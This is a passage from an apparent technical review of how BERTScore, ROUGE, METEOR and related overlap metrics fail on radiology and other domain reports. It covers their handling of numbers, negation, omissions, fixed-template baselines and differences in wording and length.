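With natural logarithms, a token in 1% of the references gets a weight of 4.6 and one in 95% gets 0.05. This should reduce the influence of template sentences. But "no" occurs in almost every chest X-ray report, and "left" and "right" in many, so the method can also give very little weight to short words that reverse a finding. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023) add in their software documentation, *bert-score 0.3.13*, that the weights become unreliable when there are few references.

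Weighting cannot fix the high score in the crack example. If "3" counted five times as much as each of the other tokens, recall would fall from 0.98 to 0.97. Even if "3" were the only token counted, recall would be 0.96, because the two numbers' embeddings have a similarity of 0.96.

Another option deals with the narrow range of the scores. Cosine similarity can be negative in theory, but in practice nearly all scores lie near the top of the scale. PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the download page for an earlier release, says that good and bad texts get very similar scores when the embeddings come from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In an example from Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, the documentation of the TorchMetrics version, "general kenobi" scores 0.9961 against "master kenobi".

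To spread the scores out, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences for each language and model. The average score of these unrelated pairs is the baseline $b$, and the rescaled score is

$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

In the software's own example, rescaling turns an F1 of 0.959 into 0.759. The baseline, which is the unrescaled score for two sentences with nothing in common, must therefore be about 0.83. Rescaling would lower the crack example from 0.98 to 0.88. It makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how texts rank, so a wrong report that scored above a correct one would still do so.

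### Validation on translations and captions

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 351 translation systems and 12 photo-captioning systems, but not on specialist reports. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of evaluation metrics, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often overlook the task for which a metric was first validated.

BERTScore's clearest gains were on single sentences. In the 2018 round of WMT, an annual translation contest, its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.550 for German-to-English sentences, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. For Chinese to English, it was 0.264, compared with 0.178. At a correlation of 0.264, BERTScore still ranks many pairs of sentences in the opposite order from human raters.

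At system level, BERTScore had less room to improve on BLEU, whose Pearson correlations were already between 0.970 and 0.986 for six of the seven languages translated into English. BERTScore's correlations for those six were between 0.988 and 0.999. For the seventh, Turkish, which had only five systems, BERTScore's correlation was 0.499, below BLEU's 0.657.

For captions, BERTScore's correlation with human judgment depended on whether the researchers used precision, recall or F1. They measured human judgment as the share of a system's captions that people rated at least as good as a human-written one. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 and precision −0.105. F1, which combines the two, had a correlation of 0.322, below METEOR's 0.606. The paper still recommends F1 as the general default because it was the most reliable for translation.

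The score also depends on the choice of model. The software supports about 130 models and uses the large version of RoBERTa for English by default, although its documentation recommends a newer one, DeBERTa, for closer agreement with human ratings. The developers used translations from the 2016 contest to choose which of a model's layers should supply the embeddings, so the default settings suit translation and were not tuned for radiology or engineering.

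According to the documentation, authors should report a code that records the model, layer and other settings. In *RadEval*, a collection of metrics for radiology text, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that earlier radiology studies used different models and numbers of layers and sometimes omitted rescaling.

### Words that fit the same gap

"Girder" and "beam" get similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, but the same is true of "3" and "9", "left" and "right", or "increased" and "decreased". The context "a crack in the ___ beam" gives a model little basis for predicting "north" rather than "south". Negation can cause the same problem, since "no fracture" and "fracture" appear in similar contexts. Oliva and colleagues warn that sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

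Greedy matching also does not check which number belongs to which object. If a reference describes "a 3 cm crack and a 9 cm dent" and the candidate swaps the two lengths, every token still has an identical counterpart. The score can fall only to the extent that a number's embedding changes with the object next to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much such context helps, using pairs of questions that contain nearly the same words in a different order. Reordering can turn "flights from New York to Florida", for example, into "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scored a true paraphrase higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685, compared with 0.536 for ROUGE-L and 0.532 for METEOR. BERTScore therefore uses word order, but it still ranked the pair wrongly in almost a third of comparisons.

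### Wrong texts that resemble the reference

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested whether BERTScore gives a higher score to a correct text in different words than to a wrong text in similar words, like candidates B and A in the inspection example. The test used German sentences, each with a faulty machine translation, an editor's corrected version, and an independent human translation.

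In the easy test, the independent translation served as the reference. The metric had to score the corrected version above the faulty one, and neither resembled the reference especially closely. In the hard test, the corrected version was the reference. The faulty translation then differed from it only where the editor had made changes, while the correct alternative used different wording throughout. BERTScore chose the correct translation this often:

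| Error in the machine translation | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Wrong inflection | 100% | 50.0% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 72.7% |

In the hard test, BERTScore did no better than chance on any kind of error except words left in German. BLEU did much worse, scoring below 13% in every category. BERTScore is therefore an improvement on counting words, but it loses most of its advantage when a wrong text copies the reference's phrasing. This often happens in domain reports because they use template sentences.

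Another experiment by Hanna and Bojar supports the same conclusion. They took sentences by learners of English, left five errors uncorrected, and scored each against another annotator's corrected version of the same sentence. The average BERTScore was 0.812, compared with only 0.587 for pairs of correct but independent translations in the German data. The texts come from different sources, so the gap is only indicative, but Hanna and Bojar attribute it to the metric's sensitivity to style. They suggest that BERTScore is better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing similar ones.

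Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) reached a compatible result when they broke down the scores of several BERT-based metrics into linguistic factors. All of them were substantially sensitive to shared words, as BLEU and ROUGE are.

### Changed numbers

How BERTScore handles numbers has received the most detailed study. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changed figures in 9,227 sentences from financial news, company filings and social media. In its introductory example, BERTScore gives 0.97 to a pair describing revenue increases of 2% and 20%. In another example, it scores "revenue increased by 4%" as closer to "40%" (0.9764) than to "3.56%" (0.9639).

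Part of the reason is how the model splits numbers into tokens. "3.56" becomes "3", "." and "56", so two of its three tokens have no obvious counterpart in a sentence that has only "4". "40" is a single token, like "4", and fits the same place in the sentence. The format of a number can therefore affect the score more than its value does.

Huang and colleagues then ran three tests. The first compared the nearest and farthest altered versions of a sentence and counted how often the nearest scored higher. The second ranked all the altered versions by score and compared that order with the size of the change, using Kendall's coefficient. The third compared changes in two different sentences, where the smaller change should score higher. They used both random changes and systematic ones, such as adding a decimal or multiplying by ten, and tried ordinary BERT and FinBERT, a version with further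 training on financial documents:

| Test | Guessing | BERT, random | BERT, systematic | FinBERT, random | FinBERT, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest against farthest | 50% | 92.1% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| Ranking all versions | 0 | 0.541 | 0.342 | 0.534 | 0.358 |
| Across two sentences | 50% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 67.7% | 48.6% |

The figures in the first row show that BERTScore responds to the size of a change when everything else in the sentence stays the same, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it "largely ignores numerical magnitude" is too strong for that case. BERTScore performs much worse across sentences, although the test may be partly responsible. The test measures a change by the raw difference between two numbers, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 counts as larger than going from 1 to 50. This difference also leaves out units, so "110 million" and "0.11 billion"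 appear to count as far apart.

For a report, how much the score changes matters more than whether it rises or falls. A wrong dose should lower the score more than a harmless rewording does, but a drop of 0.03 on the raw scale is smaller than the drop many rewordings would cause.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 newer and older models that turn a whole sentence into one embedding. In a typical item, the question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the two possible answers are that Alice owns 20% or that Alice owns 5%. The models should place the right answer closer to the question, but on average they did so only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa scored 50.8% on the basic version of the test. Models built from large language models did better, and one reached 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8. This evidence is indirect, because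 comparing a number with a threshold is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, and because BERTScore matches tokens rather than whole sentences. But the results give little reason to expect a newer encoder alone to solve the problem.

### Negated sentences and missing endings

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, introduced many kinds of errors into human-written texts and increased their number step by step. A metric passed if its score fell at each step. BERTScore passed most of the tests, including one that negated statements, such as changing "she went" to "she did not go". But a metric could pass even if its score fell only slightly, and a single added or missing "not" may be the most important difference in a radiology report.

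The effect of negation also depends on the language. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, found that negating a sentence lowered its BERTScore noticeably more in Tamil and Telugu than in the other languages. Across all types of planted error, ROUGE scores changed more than BERTScores.

In He and colleagues' tests of ordinary errors, BERTScore clearly failed only on omissions. When they cut off the ends of news summaries that were typically three sentences long, BERTScore's F1 did not fall, because precision rose enough to cancel the drop in recall. He and colleagues think this happened because different people's summaries of an article agree more at the beginning than at the end. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed the same test.

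They therefore advise authors to report precision, recall and F1 together, or to give recall more weight. As with ROUGE, recall alone would not penalise invented findings. In another test, BERTScore recall did not penalise a summary that was just a copy of the source document.

He and colleagues also caution against reading too much into such tests. BLEU passed all their translation tests, yet it agrees less well with human ratings than BERTScore does.

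### Reports longer than the input limit

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including two that mark the beginning and end of the text. Zhang and colleagues state in the documentation for their BERTScore software that it cuts off anything after the first 510. Because the models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, 510 tokens usually cover fewer than 510 words, and fewer still in text with specialist vocabulary.

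The Findings section of a chest X-ray report normally fits within the embedding model's input limit, but a long consultation note or a situation report may not. BERTScore ignores any text past the limit, so a candidate could give the wrong drug dose in its final paragraph, or omit that paragraph, without lowering its score.

Lightning AI's TorchMetrics documentation is less clear. It describes a maximum length of 512, beyond which the program trims the text, but also lists a separate truncation setting that is off by default. Users with long reports need to check what their version does.

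The BERTScore documentation suggests XLNet for longer texts and lists support for Longformer. A newer package, modern_bert_score, defaults to ModernBERT, which is designed for long inputs. A longer limit lets BERTScore compare the end of a long report, but it does not change how the matching works.

### Encoders trained on specialist text

The obvious way to adapt BERTScore to a field is to replace its encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. The BERTScore software offers SciBERT for scientific English. Training on specialist text should teach an encoder which terms are related, but FinBERT's results show that it does not necessarily improve how the encoder handles numbers.

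Xu and colleagues trained a radiology encoder on the Findings and Impression sections of three large collections of chest X-ray reports. They started from ModernBERT and used contrastive learning, which trains a model to place matching texts close together and others further apart. In a test where the encoder retrieved the five closest matches to a given report, 60.3% of the matches shared a diagnosis label with it, compared with 46.6% for ordinary BERT and 38.6% for a ModernBERT trained on clinical text. The clinical model's low result suggests that the contrastive training mattered at least as much as the specialist vocabulary.

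The gain was much smaller when Xu and colleagues used the encoder for scoring. Radiologists had counted the clinically significant errors in 624 machine-written reports, so a good metric should correlate negatively with their counts. Across all the reports, Kendall's coefficient was −0.076 with the radiology encoder and −0.027 with ordinary BERTScore. Only the radiology encoder's coefficient differed reliably from zero, but the margins of error overlap so much that the radiology version may not be better. In comparisons among three candidate reports for the same study, ordinary BERTScore reached −0.160 and the radiology version was not among the top three metrics.

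The radiology encoder also showed no reliable link with the number of errors in a finding's location (−0.040) or severity (−0.033). Its retrieval test could not have revealed this weakness, because reports of fluid around the left lung and around the right lung share the same label.

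## Why a wrong or missing fact barely lowers the score

ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore all average over tokens or n-grams, so one wrong word removes at most a few of the many matches that make up the score, whatever the word means.

### The cost of one wrong word

Suppose a candidate copies a reference of $n$ tokens except for one word, such as "right" instead of "left". ROUGE-1 finds $n-1$ matches among $n$ words in each text, so precision, recall and F1 all fall from 1 to $(n-1)/n$. ROUGE-L falls by the same amount, because the remaining words are still in order. ROUGE-2 loses the two bigrams that contain the word, or one if the word comes first or last. BERTScore still pairs the wrong word with its most similar counterpart and gives partial credit for their similarity $s$. The losses are

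$$\text{ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L: } \frac{1}{n} \qquad \text{ROUGE-2: at most } \frac{2}{n-1} \qquad \text{BERTScore: about } \frac{1-s}{n}$$

The BERTScore formula is only an approximation. It treats every other token as a perfect match, whereas changing one word also changes the contextual embeddings of its neighbours, so the real loss can be larger. With $s$ at 0.96, the value for "3" and "9" in the invented crack example, the formulas give:

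| Length of report | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 0.067 | 0.143 | 0.003 |
| 200 tokens | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

METEOR drops by about as much as ROUGE-1 because the penalty for one extra chunk is tiny. Candidate A in the inspection example has two wrong words out of 15 and loses twice the ROUGE-1 figure in the first row.

A wrong fact also barely lowers the score when the rest of the candidate only partly matches the reference. A 200-word candidate that names the correct side and shares 60 words with a 200-word reference has a ROUGE-1 of 0.300. If it named the wrong side, it would share 59 words and its score would fall to 0.295. A system that made this error once in every such report would lose half a point on a 100-point scale, which is as much as the average gap Grusky found between the leading news summarisers.

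Real reports fit the formula well. In *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024) changed the location of a finding in 187 chest X-ray reports. The altered reports still averaged 0.99 on BERTScore and 0.98 on ROUGE-L, the score the formula gives for a 50-word report.

An overlap metric lowers the score according to how many words differ, and none of these formulas has a term for the consequences of an error. As Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) write in *RadMatch*, changing "left" to "right" or missing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) can redirect a patient's care, while rewording a benign calcification does not.

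### Different errors in the same report

A short invented X-ray report shows what this means for different types of error. The reference has 30 words:

"The heart is normal in size. The mediastinum is normal. 4 mm nodule in left lung. There is no pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion. The bony structures are intact."

Each row below shows one change to it. The scores ignore punctuation and use exact matching, with METEOR's original parameters. ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 F1 in every row.

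| Change | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: "osseous" for "bony" | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.967 |
| Measurement: "14 mm" for "4 mm" | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.967 |
| Side: "right lung" for "left lung" | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.967 |
| "No" dropped before "pneumothorax" | 0.967 | 0.983 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| Invented finding added: "small hiatal hernia" | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
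| Contradiction added: "pneumothorax is present" | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| Nodule sentence omitted | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.846 | 0.816 |

Replacing "bony" with a synonym lowers the score exactly as much as moving the nodule to the other lung or more than tripling its size. Dropping "no" falsely indicates a collapsed lung but lowers the score less than the synonym does, because every word left in the candidate matches the reference and only recall falls.

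BERTScore may also drop very little when the candidate omits the "no" before "pneumothorax". Greedy matching can pair that "no" in the reference with the "no" before "pleural effusion" in the candidate. Most of the drop would then have to come from the change in the embedding of "pneumothorax" itself.

The contradictory candidate states both that there is no pneumothorax and that there is one. A physician could not use it without looking at the image again. None of the overlap metrics compares sentences within a candidate, so ROUGE counts the contradiction as three extra words, just as it does the invented hernia. BERTScore probably penalises it less than the hernia, because "pneumothorax" and "is" both have close counterparts in the reference.

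The omission lowers the score more than any other change in the table, mainly because the nodule sentence is a fifth of this short report. Omitting $k$ words of an $n$-word reference lowers ROUGE-1 recall by $k/n$. F1 falls by only $k/(2n-k)$, roughly half as much, because precision stays at 1. In a 200-word report, omitting the same six words would leave recall at 0.970 and F1 at 0.985.

F1 can therefore be higher for an incomplete report than for a complete one. A candidate that keeps the whole reference and adds the harmless sentence "comparison is made with the previous chest radiograph" has an F1 of 0.882, while the candidate without the nodule has 0.889. Recall ranks the two correctly, at 1 and 0.8, but it is also 1 for the candidates with the invented hernia and the contradiction. METEOR, which gives most of its weight to recall, falls by only 0.01 for each of these errors. Omitting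 "the heart is normal in size" instead of the nodule would also give a recall of 0.8, because both omissions are six words long and recall doesn't depend on which words are missing.

Researchers often acknowledge the problem but report the scores anyway. *DiffVP* (2026), a paper on generating CT reports, notes that reports with opposite diagnostic meanings may get similar scores. It still reports BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, along with a check of 18 abnormality labels.

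### Reports written without looking at the image

Because reports share standard phrases, a text with no facts about the patient can score well. In the example above, a text written in advance could keep every normal sentence and replace the nodule finding with "the lungs are clear". Its ROUGE-1 against the reference would be 0.828. Real radiologists vary their wording more, so a fixed text scores much lower on real reports, but so do the systems it is compared with.

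*Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Boag, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared neural networks with simple methods, such as retrieving a random report or building sentences from common n-grams. BLEU and CIDEr, a metric from image captioning, scored random but grammatical clinical sentences higher than the n-gram text, although the n-gram text was clinically more accurate. The more sophisticated models still did best on both the overlap scores and clinical correctness, so the metrics did detect large differences in quality. *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (2020) also found that naive approaches came close to the best published scores.

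Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, tested two fixed reports, each given unchanged to every patient. They used 2,775 records from a public Indiana University collection, in which about 70% of the reports are normal. The first fixed report was the training report with the highest BLEU-4 score (BLEU with runs of up to four words) against the whole training set. The second was a string of the most frequent words, joined along common word pairs without regard for grammar or meaning.

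They also took the reports of three trained models and shuffled them, so that each patient's reference faced a report written for someone else's X-ray. The averages over five test sets were:

| Source of the candidate reports | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.105 | 0.162 | 0.298 |
| The same, shuffled | 0.088 | 0.152 | 0.285 |
| Multimodal Recurrent Attention | 0.094 | 0.162 | 0.280 |
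| The same, shuffled | 0.092 | 0.162 | 0.269 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.107 | 0.161 | 0.311 |
| The same, shuffled | 0.092 | 0.148 | 0.288 |
| One fixed training report | 0.130 | 0.183 | 0.277 |
| One string of frequent words | 0.115 | 0.213 | 0.276 |

Both fixed texts scored higher than all three models on BLEU-4 and METEOR. The meaningless string had the highest METEOR score. Shuffling lowered most scores a little, but the only statistically significant drop was CDGPT2's on ROUGE-L.

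ROUGE-L was the exception, scoring all three models slightly above the fixed texts. Babar and colleagues attribute this to ROUGE's emphasis on recall, since one report can cover only part of what all the others contain. That cannot be the whole explanation, because METEOR emphasises recall more strongly yet ranked the fixed texts first. On MIMIC-CXR, a much larger collection, the fixed training report scored 0.306 on ROUGE-L, almost the same as the best published model's 0.307.

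Even on the Indiana X-rays with abnormalities, the fixed report had a METEOR score of 0.162, level with CDGPT2 and above the other two models. Babar and colleagues explain that few patients have something wrong with the heart, lungs and bones at once, so a report that calls everything normal is right about most topics even when the patient is ill.

These results have two limits. The fixed training report had an advantage because it was selected for its BLEU-4 score, and the trained models are now old. The shuffling test suggests that those models made little use of the image, so the table is as much evidence of their weakness as it is about the metrics. But a reader could not have discovered that weakness from the METEOR column alone.

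Newer studies have repeated the comparison with current models, using metrics that check findings or errors instead of overlap. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, November 2026) tested a constant "normal" report and the most common report. On GREEN, a metric in which a language model counts clinically significant errors, the most common report scored 0.188 on MIMIC-CXR, well below the best model's 0.320. On OpenI, which comes from the same Indiana collection that Babar and colleagues used, it scored 0.649, and no model did better. Other scores put it behind CheXOne, one of the stronger models, with a small gap on a comparison of clinical terms and their relations (0.300 against 0.344) and a very large one on an average over disease labels (0.040 against 0.268).

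Corbière and colleagues ran a similar check on 23 models with their own error-counting method. Several chest X-ray models beat a fixed template that describes a normal scan and was written without the image. Most CT models made a higher number of significant errors than the template did, because they added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported. The template is therefore still a hard baseline to beat in 2026, and an overlap score for a radiology system means little without the template's score for comparison.

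### Shared topic or shared information

The word counts explain why an error barely lowers the score, but not what a high score reflects. Deutsch and Roth (2021) investigated this in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries* by examining which matched tokens produce the scores. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both match tokens in the candidate to tokens in the reference and add up the strengths of the matches, so each match's share of the total is easy to calculate.

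Deutsch and Roth's main data were news summaries from 58 systems in a 2008 contest. Each summary covered about ten articles. Experts had already marked every phrase in the summaries and references that expressed the same unit of information. Deutsch and Roth calculated how much of each score came from links between phrases with the same mark. These links accounted for an average of 25% of the ROUGE score and 15% of the BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper limit because, when a repeated word allowed several possible links, they chose the most favourable one. Shared information accounted for at most three quarters of either score in any summary.

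A second analysis sorted the links by grammar. "Topic" links join single keywords such as nouns, names, verbs and numbers. "Information" links require a verb to match together with its subject or object, which indicates who did what. A link can belong to several categories, so the shares do not add up to 100%:

| Type of link | ROUGE, 2008 contest | BERTScore, 2008 contest | ROUGE, CNN/DailyMail news | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail news |
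|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Stopwords | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Information | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

Numbers, which are often the most important part of a domain report, accounted for only 1.5% of the ROUGE score and 1.7% of the BERTScore on the contest summaries. Deutsch and Roth did not break METEOR down in this way. METEOR's scores on individual summaries correlated at 0.91 with ROUGE-1 but only 0.63 with the experts' count of shared information, which suggests it behaves much like ROUGE.

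The 2.2% figure should not be applied to radiology. "4 mm nodule in left lung" has no verb, so a match on the whole phrase would add nothing to the information category. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that their grammatical test misses facts like a person's nationality in "the Turkish journalist". The 25% and 15% figures are more reliable because they are based on the experts' reading of each phrase, although they too come only from news.

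These findings also help explain why ROUGE did so well in its validation. When Deutsch and Roth counted only matches inside noun phrases, which contain almost no information about what happened, ROUGE's system-level correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. Among news summarisers, a system that picks the right topics tends to be a good one. In chest X-ray reports, the topics are nearly the same for every patient, so matches on "heart", "lung" and "effusion" do little to distinguish a correct report from a wrong one.

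Situation reports vary more in their topics, but overlap scores did not reflect topic coverage there either. Kumar found no clear relationship between ROUGE-L and how many of the 15 expected types of information a report contained, and found that BERTScore tended to be lower for the more complete reports.

### Weighting rare words and dropping common ones

If routine words supply most of the score, an obvious remedy is to count them less. With a weight $w_i$ for each reference token, one wrong token $k$ lowers recall by about

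$$\frac{w_k\,(1-s)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s$ is 0 for a metric that counts only exact matches. Suppose the 30 words of the X-ray example have an average inverse document frequency of 1.5, for a total of 45. If "4" occurs in 1% of the reference reports, its weight is 4.6, and getting it wrong lowers recall by 0.10 instead of 0.033. That is a real improvement. But if "left" occurs in 40% of reports, its weight is 0.92 and a wrong side costs 0.020, less than before. A "no" that occurs in 95% of reports has a weight of 0.05, and dropping it costs 0.001.

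Removing stopwords altogether has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Many general English stopword lists include "no" and "not". Without "the", "is", "in", "there", "are" and "no", the example report has 16 words left. Naming the wrong side then lowers the score by 0.063, almost twice as much as before. Dropping "no" doesn't lower the score at all, since "there is no pneumothorax" and "there is pneumothorax" both become "pneumothorax". Taking "no" off the list would fix this case, but most of the remaining matches would still be topic words.

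CIDEr gives less weight to phrases that occur in many reports. In the Indiana experiment, this weighting removed the fixed texts' advantage. The fixed training report scored 0.267 on a variant called CIDEr-D, compared with 0.330 for Show, Attend and Tell and 0.324 for CDGPT2. But when Babar and colleagues chose the fixed report to suit CIDEr-D instead of BLEU, it scored 0.321, about the same as those two trained models, even though a fixed report ignores the image. In the test by Boag and colleagues, CIDEr, like BLEU, also gave random sentences the higher score.

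BERTScore has a similar optional weighting, but not all users switch it on. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, lists the weighting as off in its settings.

The weights of "no" and "left" could be raised by hand, but each word would still have the same weight for every patient, and the importance of a statement depends on why the physician ordered the scan. In the scheme used by Corbière and colleagues, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the scan was looking for a blood clot in the lungs. The scheme classes a negative statement that answers no clinical question as routine, and does not count leaving it out as an error.

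## Why a correct report in other words scores low

Overlap metrics also give low scores to correct reports that are worded differently from the reference. Candidate B gave the crack's length and location correctly but came last because it shared only four words with the reference. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in radiology, where n-gram metrics underestimate the quality of reports that keep the clinical meaning but change the wording.

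### Ways to write the same finding

Jeong and colleagues worked with a board-certified radiologist to list ways chest X-ray reports can differ while the clinical interpretation stays the same. The table gives scores for some of these differences and a few others. The pairs for synonyms, headings, implied negatives and detail are theirs, and the rest are invented. ROUGE scores are F1 without stemming, ROUGE-L is the sentence-level version, and METEOR uses exact matching and its original parameters.

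| Difference | Reference | Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "cardiomegaly" | "enlarged cardiac silhouette" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abbreviation | "patient reports shortness of breath" | "patient reports SOB" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.391 |
| Unit | "the nodule measures 3 cm" | "the nodule measures 30 mm" | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.589 |
| Order | "heart size is normal. no pneumothorax." | "no pneumothorax. heart size is normal." | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.981 |
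| Headings instead of prose | "the cardiomediastinal silhouette is normal. the lungs are well expanded and clear." | "cardiomediastinal: normal silhouette. lungs: well expanded and clear." | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.605 |
| Negatives merged | "no focal consolidation. no pneumothorax. no pleural effusion." | "no focal consolidation, pneumothorax or pleural effusion." | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.712 |
| Negatives implied | "no focal consolidation. no pneumothorax. no pleural effusion." | "the lungs are clear. pleural spaces are normal." | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
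| Less detail | "a pulmonary nodule is present in the right upper lobe anterior segment" | "right lung pulmonary nodule" | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.228 |

Cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart, so the two texts in the first row mean the same thing, but they share no words. METEOR's synonym stage does not help because it matches only single words. "SOB", a common clinical abbreviation for shortness of breath, causes the same problem. Only BERTScore gives credit in both cases, and the amount depends on whether its encoder was trained on text that uses the two terms in similar ways.

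None of the metrics converts units. BERTScore stays high for "30 mm" because "30" and "mm" resemble "3" and "cm", but it also stays high for "9 cm", so its high score does not depend on the two lengths being equal. ROUGE-1 would give the wrong "9 cm" a score of 0.8, higher than its score for the correct "30 mm".

Changing the order lowers the scores much less. ROUGE-1 does not change, and METEOR subtracts only 2% because the matches still form two long chunks. BERTScore can match a token anywhere in the text, so it falls only to the extent that the new context changes the embeddings. ROUGE-L falls by a third here, although its summary-level version would give a full score.

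The version with headings leaves out "the", "is" and "are", which carry no clinical information. That lowers ROUGE-1 to 0.8, and the headings also break METEOR's matches into five chunks. Removing stopwords would bring ROUGE-1 back to 1, but it could also remove "no" from other sentences.

If the candidate merges the three negatives, it has one "no" where the reference has three. ROUGE and METEOR count the other two as missing, while BERTScore's greedy matching can match all three to the same "no". If the candidate only implies the negatives, by calling the lungs clear and the pleural spaces normal, only "pleural" matches. BERTScore can give partial credit for related terms, but it has no step for inferring that normal pleural spaces contain no effusion.

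Less detail lowers recall in every metric, and METEOR falls furthest because it gives recall the most weight. This change is also the hardest in the table to call harmless, since a surgeon may need to know which lobe contains the nodule. In Jeong and colleagues' study, radiologists judged 89.4% of the rewritten pairs fully equivalent and found a minor discrepancy in another 9.4%. Minor discrepancies were more common when the rewrite changed the level of detail. The radiologists were unanimous in these judgments for only 68.5% of pairs.

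A finding can also appear in a different section. Some radiologists compare the image with an earlier one in the Findings, some in the Impression and some in both. If an evaluation scores only the Findings, a candidate that makes the comparison there gets no credit for it when the radiologist put it only in the Impression.

These differences in wording do not cancel out over many reports, because each system tends to use the same terms repeatedly. On one test set of 10,000 studies, MedVersa used "cardiomediastinal", a single term for the heart and the space around it, in 59.6% of its reports. Another system, MedGemma-4B, used the term in 0.7% and usually named the structures separately. Whichever style the reference radiologists prefer, one of the two systems repeatedly loses matches for a reason unrelated to the accuracy of its findings.

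### Why length matters

A candidate that contains more than the reference loses precision even if every addition is true. Suppose the candidate has $c$ words and the reference $r$. The number of matches cannot exceed the length of the shorter text, so

$$\text{ROUGE-1 } F_1 \le \frac{2\min(c,r)}{c+r}$$

The highest possible scores are therefore:

| Length of candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR, before the penalty |
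|---|---|---|
| Half the reference | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| Same as the reference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Twice the reference | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| Three times the reference | 0.500 | 0.833 |

METEOR penalizes long candidates much less than short ones. Length sets no fixed ceiling on BERTScore, because each extra token is scored by its similarity to the closest reference token. If a candidate repeats the reference and adds an equal number of tokens with an average similarity of 0.85, its F1 is 0.961. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 would lower that to 0.77.

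Reports of a normal image can differ greatly in length. In one example, Jeong and colleagues offer two alternative ways to report such an image. The exhaustive report has 50 words and covers the patient's position, the windpipe and the absence of tubes, while the minimal one has 16 words. ROUGE-1 between them is 0.303, and the formula allows at most 0.485 at those lengths, whatever the wording.

In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries had the highest average ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L of the models compared. The references were notably short, and the study suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo may have scored highest because its summaries were the shortest of the machine summaries.

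Whether extra material deserves a penalty depends on the reader. Mayfield and colleagues recommend not penalising a sentence that accurately reflects its cited source, even if no assessor listed its content in advance, because another reader might consider it important. An overlap metric with a precision term lowers the score for every such sentence. To discourage padding, they suggest limiting the report's length instead.

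### What is wrong with the reference

A human-written report is one person's reading of the case, but most evaluations treat it as the correct answer. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, asked 501 radiologists and trainees to talk through chest X-rays that already had a report. When the original report recorded a pleural effusion, the new readers mentioned one 82.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for pneumothorax and 37.4% for pneumonia. When they disagreed, either side could be right. A generated report that left out the pneumonia would score lower against the original report, although many radiologists would have left it out too.

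Checking the references for errors first is hard. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each study, and more than 80% of the errors and omissions they flagged were each flagged by only one reviewer. Some of these were probably real mistakes, and others matters of opinion.

A reference may also contain facts that cannot be determined from the system's input. "Moderate cardiomegaly is stable" compares today's X-ray with an earlier one. A system that receives only today's image can justify "moderate cardiomegaly", which has a ROUGE-1 of 0.667 against that sentence. If the system adds "is stable" without evidence, the score rises to 1. The same unsupported addition would raise the score for every patient whose condition had not changed.

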